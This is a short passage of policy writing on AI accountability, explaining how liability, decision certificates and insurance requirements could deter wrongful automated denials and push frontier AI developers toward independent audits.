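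Liability gives the insurer a reason to look for problems that nobody outside can see. Suppose each wrongful denial of an operation saves the insurer $10,000, and one in ten leads to a successful lawsuit. The insurer will still profit from such denials unless the average award is above $100,000. A certificate that shows which model made the decision could help more patients win, which would lower the award needed to deter the insurer.

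The threat of lawsuits does not show that the system is safe, and it deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Liability insurance can cover some of that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments buy only from leading AI developers that have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. The insurer would lose money if the developer's safety claims were false, so it would have its own reason to demand an audit.
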